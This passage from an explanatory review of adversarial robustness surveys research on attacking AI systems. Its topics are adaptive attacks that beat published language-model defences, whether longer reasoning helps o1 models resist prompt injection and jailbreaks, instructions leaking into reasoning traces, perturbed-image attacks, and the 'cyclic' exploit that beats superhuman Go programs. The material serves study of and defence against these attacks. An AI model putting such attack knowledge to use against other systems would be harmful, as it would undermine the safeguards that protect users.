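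Success rates like these are lower bounds, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound for the same reason. Ten steps is a short gradient search, and Howe and colleagues ran theirs for up to 128. Ehghaghi and colleagues also cite tests by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent language-model defences with success rates above 90%, although the papers proposing those defences had reported rates near zero. Tramèr and colleagues got a similar result when they attacked image defences in 2020.

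The figures in the table show how robustness changes with size and training in small open models, but they don't estimate the robustness of the leading commercial ones. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of 2026, and developers of commercial models probably also use separate filters to check inputs and outputs, as Howe and colleagues note.

### Letting a model reason for longer

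Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning protects o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, without training them against the attacks. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker wrote to make it give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attack fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same was true in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

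Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules while it was set to different levels of reasoning, five in all. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning generally improves ordinary performance too.

Longer reasoning didn't help against rewritten harmful requests, where the automated attacker still needed only a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, which may have counted attacks as successful when the rewritten request and the reply no longer broke the model's rules. This explanation is plausible, but it also favors the model's developer. Raters who knew the rules and judged the replies independently could check it.

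In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12 open models when they varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

They then looked at the reasoning itself, which some developers show to users. Here longer reasoning made things worse. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases with no sign of the planted instruction in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. If every token carries a risk p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is

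1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The measure is strict because it counts any mention of a planted instruction, even though the model may go on to reject it. Wu and colleagues warn that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. The danger is greater when the attacker is after a secret password, or when the model can use outside tools while it is still reasoning.

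Longer reasoning helps much less against perturbed images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a multimodal version of o1 on pictures perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool a different model, Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Even that improvement may not be due to greater robustness, because the model also got better at unperturbed pictures.

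McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can only use reasoning to resist an attack if it can still make sense of the attacked input. They compared three similar models that answer questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with extensive training. Under attack, the models' average scores on four benchmarks were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and used PGD to try to make each model repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on the most robust model, made little difference to the middle one and didn't help the least robust one.

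In another example, a larger reasoning model had to identify a weevil in a perturbed photograph. It wrote that the insect's characteristic snout was absent and got the answer wrong. After adversarial training of the part that processes images, the model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model evidently had time to reason but started from a false description of the picture. For images, then, reasoning seems able to add to the robustness a network already has, but not to replace it.

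### Superhuman Go programs

Go avoids several of the difficulties with text. The rules fix which moves an attacker may make, and every game has a clear winner. The best programs also play far better than any person. They learn by self-play, playing huge numbers of games against themselves. To choose a move, they combine a neural network's evaluation of the position with a search through possible continuations. Searching more positions, counted in "visits", makes a program stronger.

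In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play, and it could still win when KataGo used ten million.

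The adversary is a poor player in general and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one mistake. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around some of its opponent's stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned this "cyclic" attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

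*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added hand-made cyclic positions to its training. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the convolutional networks that most Go programs use.

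| Program attacked | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| With added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| With added positions, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| With added positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
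| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds of training, the separately trained adversary could hardly win once KataGo searched more deeply. But every defended program still lost a large share of its games to at least one new adversary. One that needed less than 5% of the compute spent on its opponent won 81% of their games. Most of the successful attacks were also cyclic, with slightly different shapes that would be no harder for a human player to handle.

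### Does capability bring robustness?

The best Go programs still lose to a weak player using one trick, even though they play far better than people on average and the game has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attacks. This is strong evidence that skill measured on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case.

Capability can still help robustness. Larger language models gain more from each round of adversarial training and are more robust when the attacker moves the added string. Longer reasoning helps when the rule is clear and the model can read its input correctly, and deeper search makes most of the Go adversaries less successful. Scale also helps image classifiers that train on attacked images. Zaremba and colleagues cite one with about a billion parameters that reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. In most of these cases,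 someone had trained the system against attacks or told it what to resist, and the extra capability made this more effective.

Tseng and colleagues see some grounds for hope because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore protect against all of them. The bottleneck is finding attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend over their nine rounds.

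### Do the causes proposed for images explain the Go failures?

The geometric explanations fit the cyclic attack badly. They describe how thousands of tiny changes to an input add up, but this attack consists of ordinary, visible stones, and a person can understand and repeat it. Architecture is also unlikely to be the cause. The attack works on several other Go programs, and the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits without retraining. Tseng and colleagues didn't measure superposition, so their results neither support nor exclude it as an explanation.

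The explanation that comes closest to carrying over is that networks learn patterns that usually predict well but can mislead. KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule, which fails on large rings. Such a rule would be right in nearly all self-play games, much as a fragile texture predicts the right label for nearly all photographs. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are responsible, as he thought they might be, but any network could learn the same shortcut from the training games. The rule would still not be a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because the attacker doesn't reverse it with a small perturbation, but steers the game into a kind of position where it fails.

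Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself shares its opponent's blind spots, so it is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge. But missing experience can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo kept losing to new cyclic attacks after training on many cyclic positions. It learned to handle the positions it had seen without learning the general idea, which human amateurs pick up easily.
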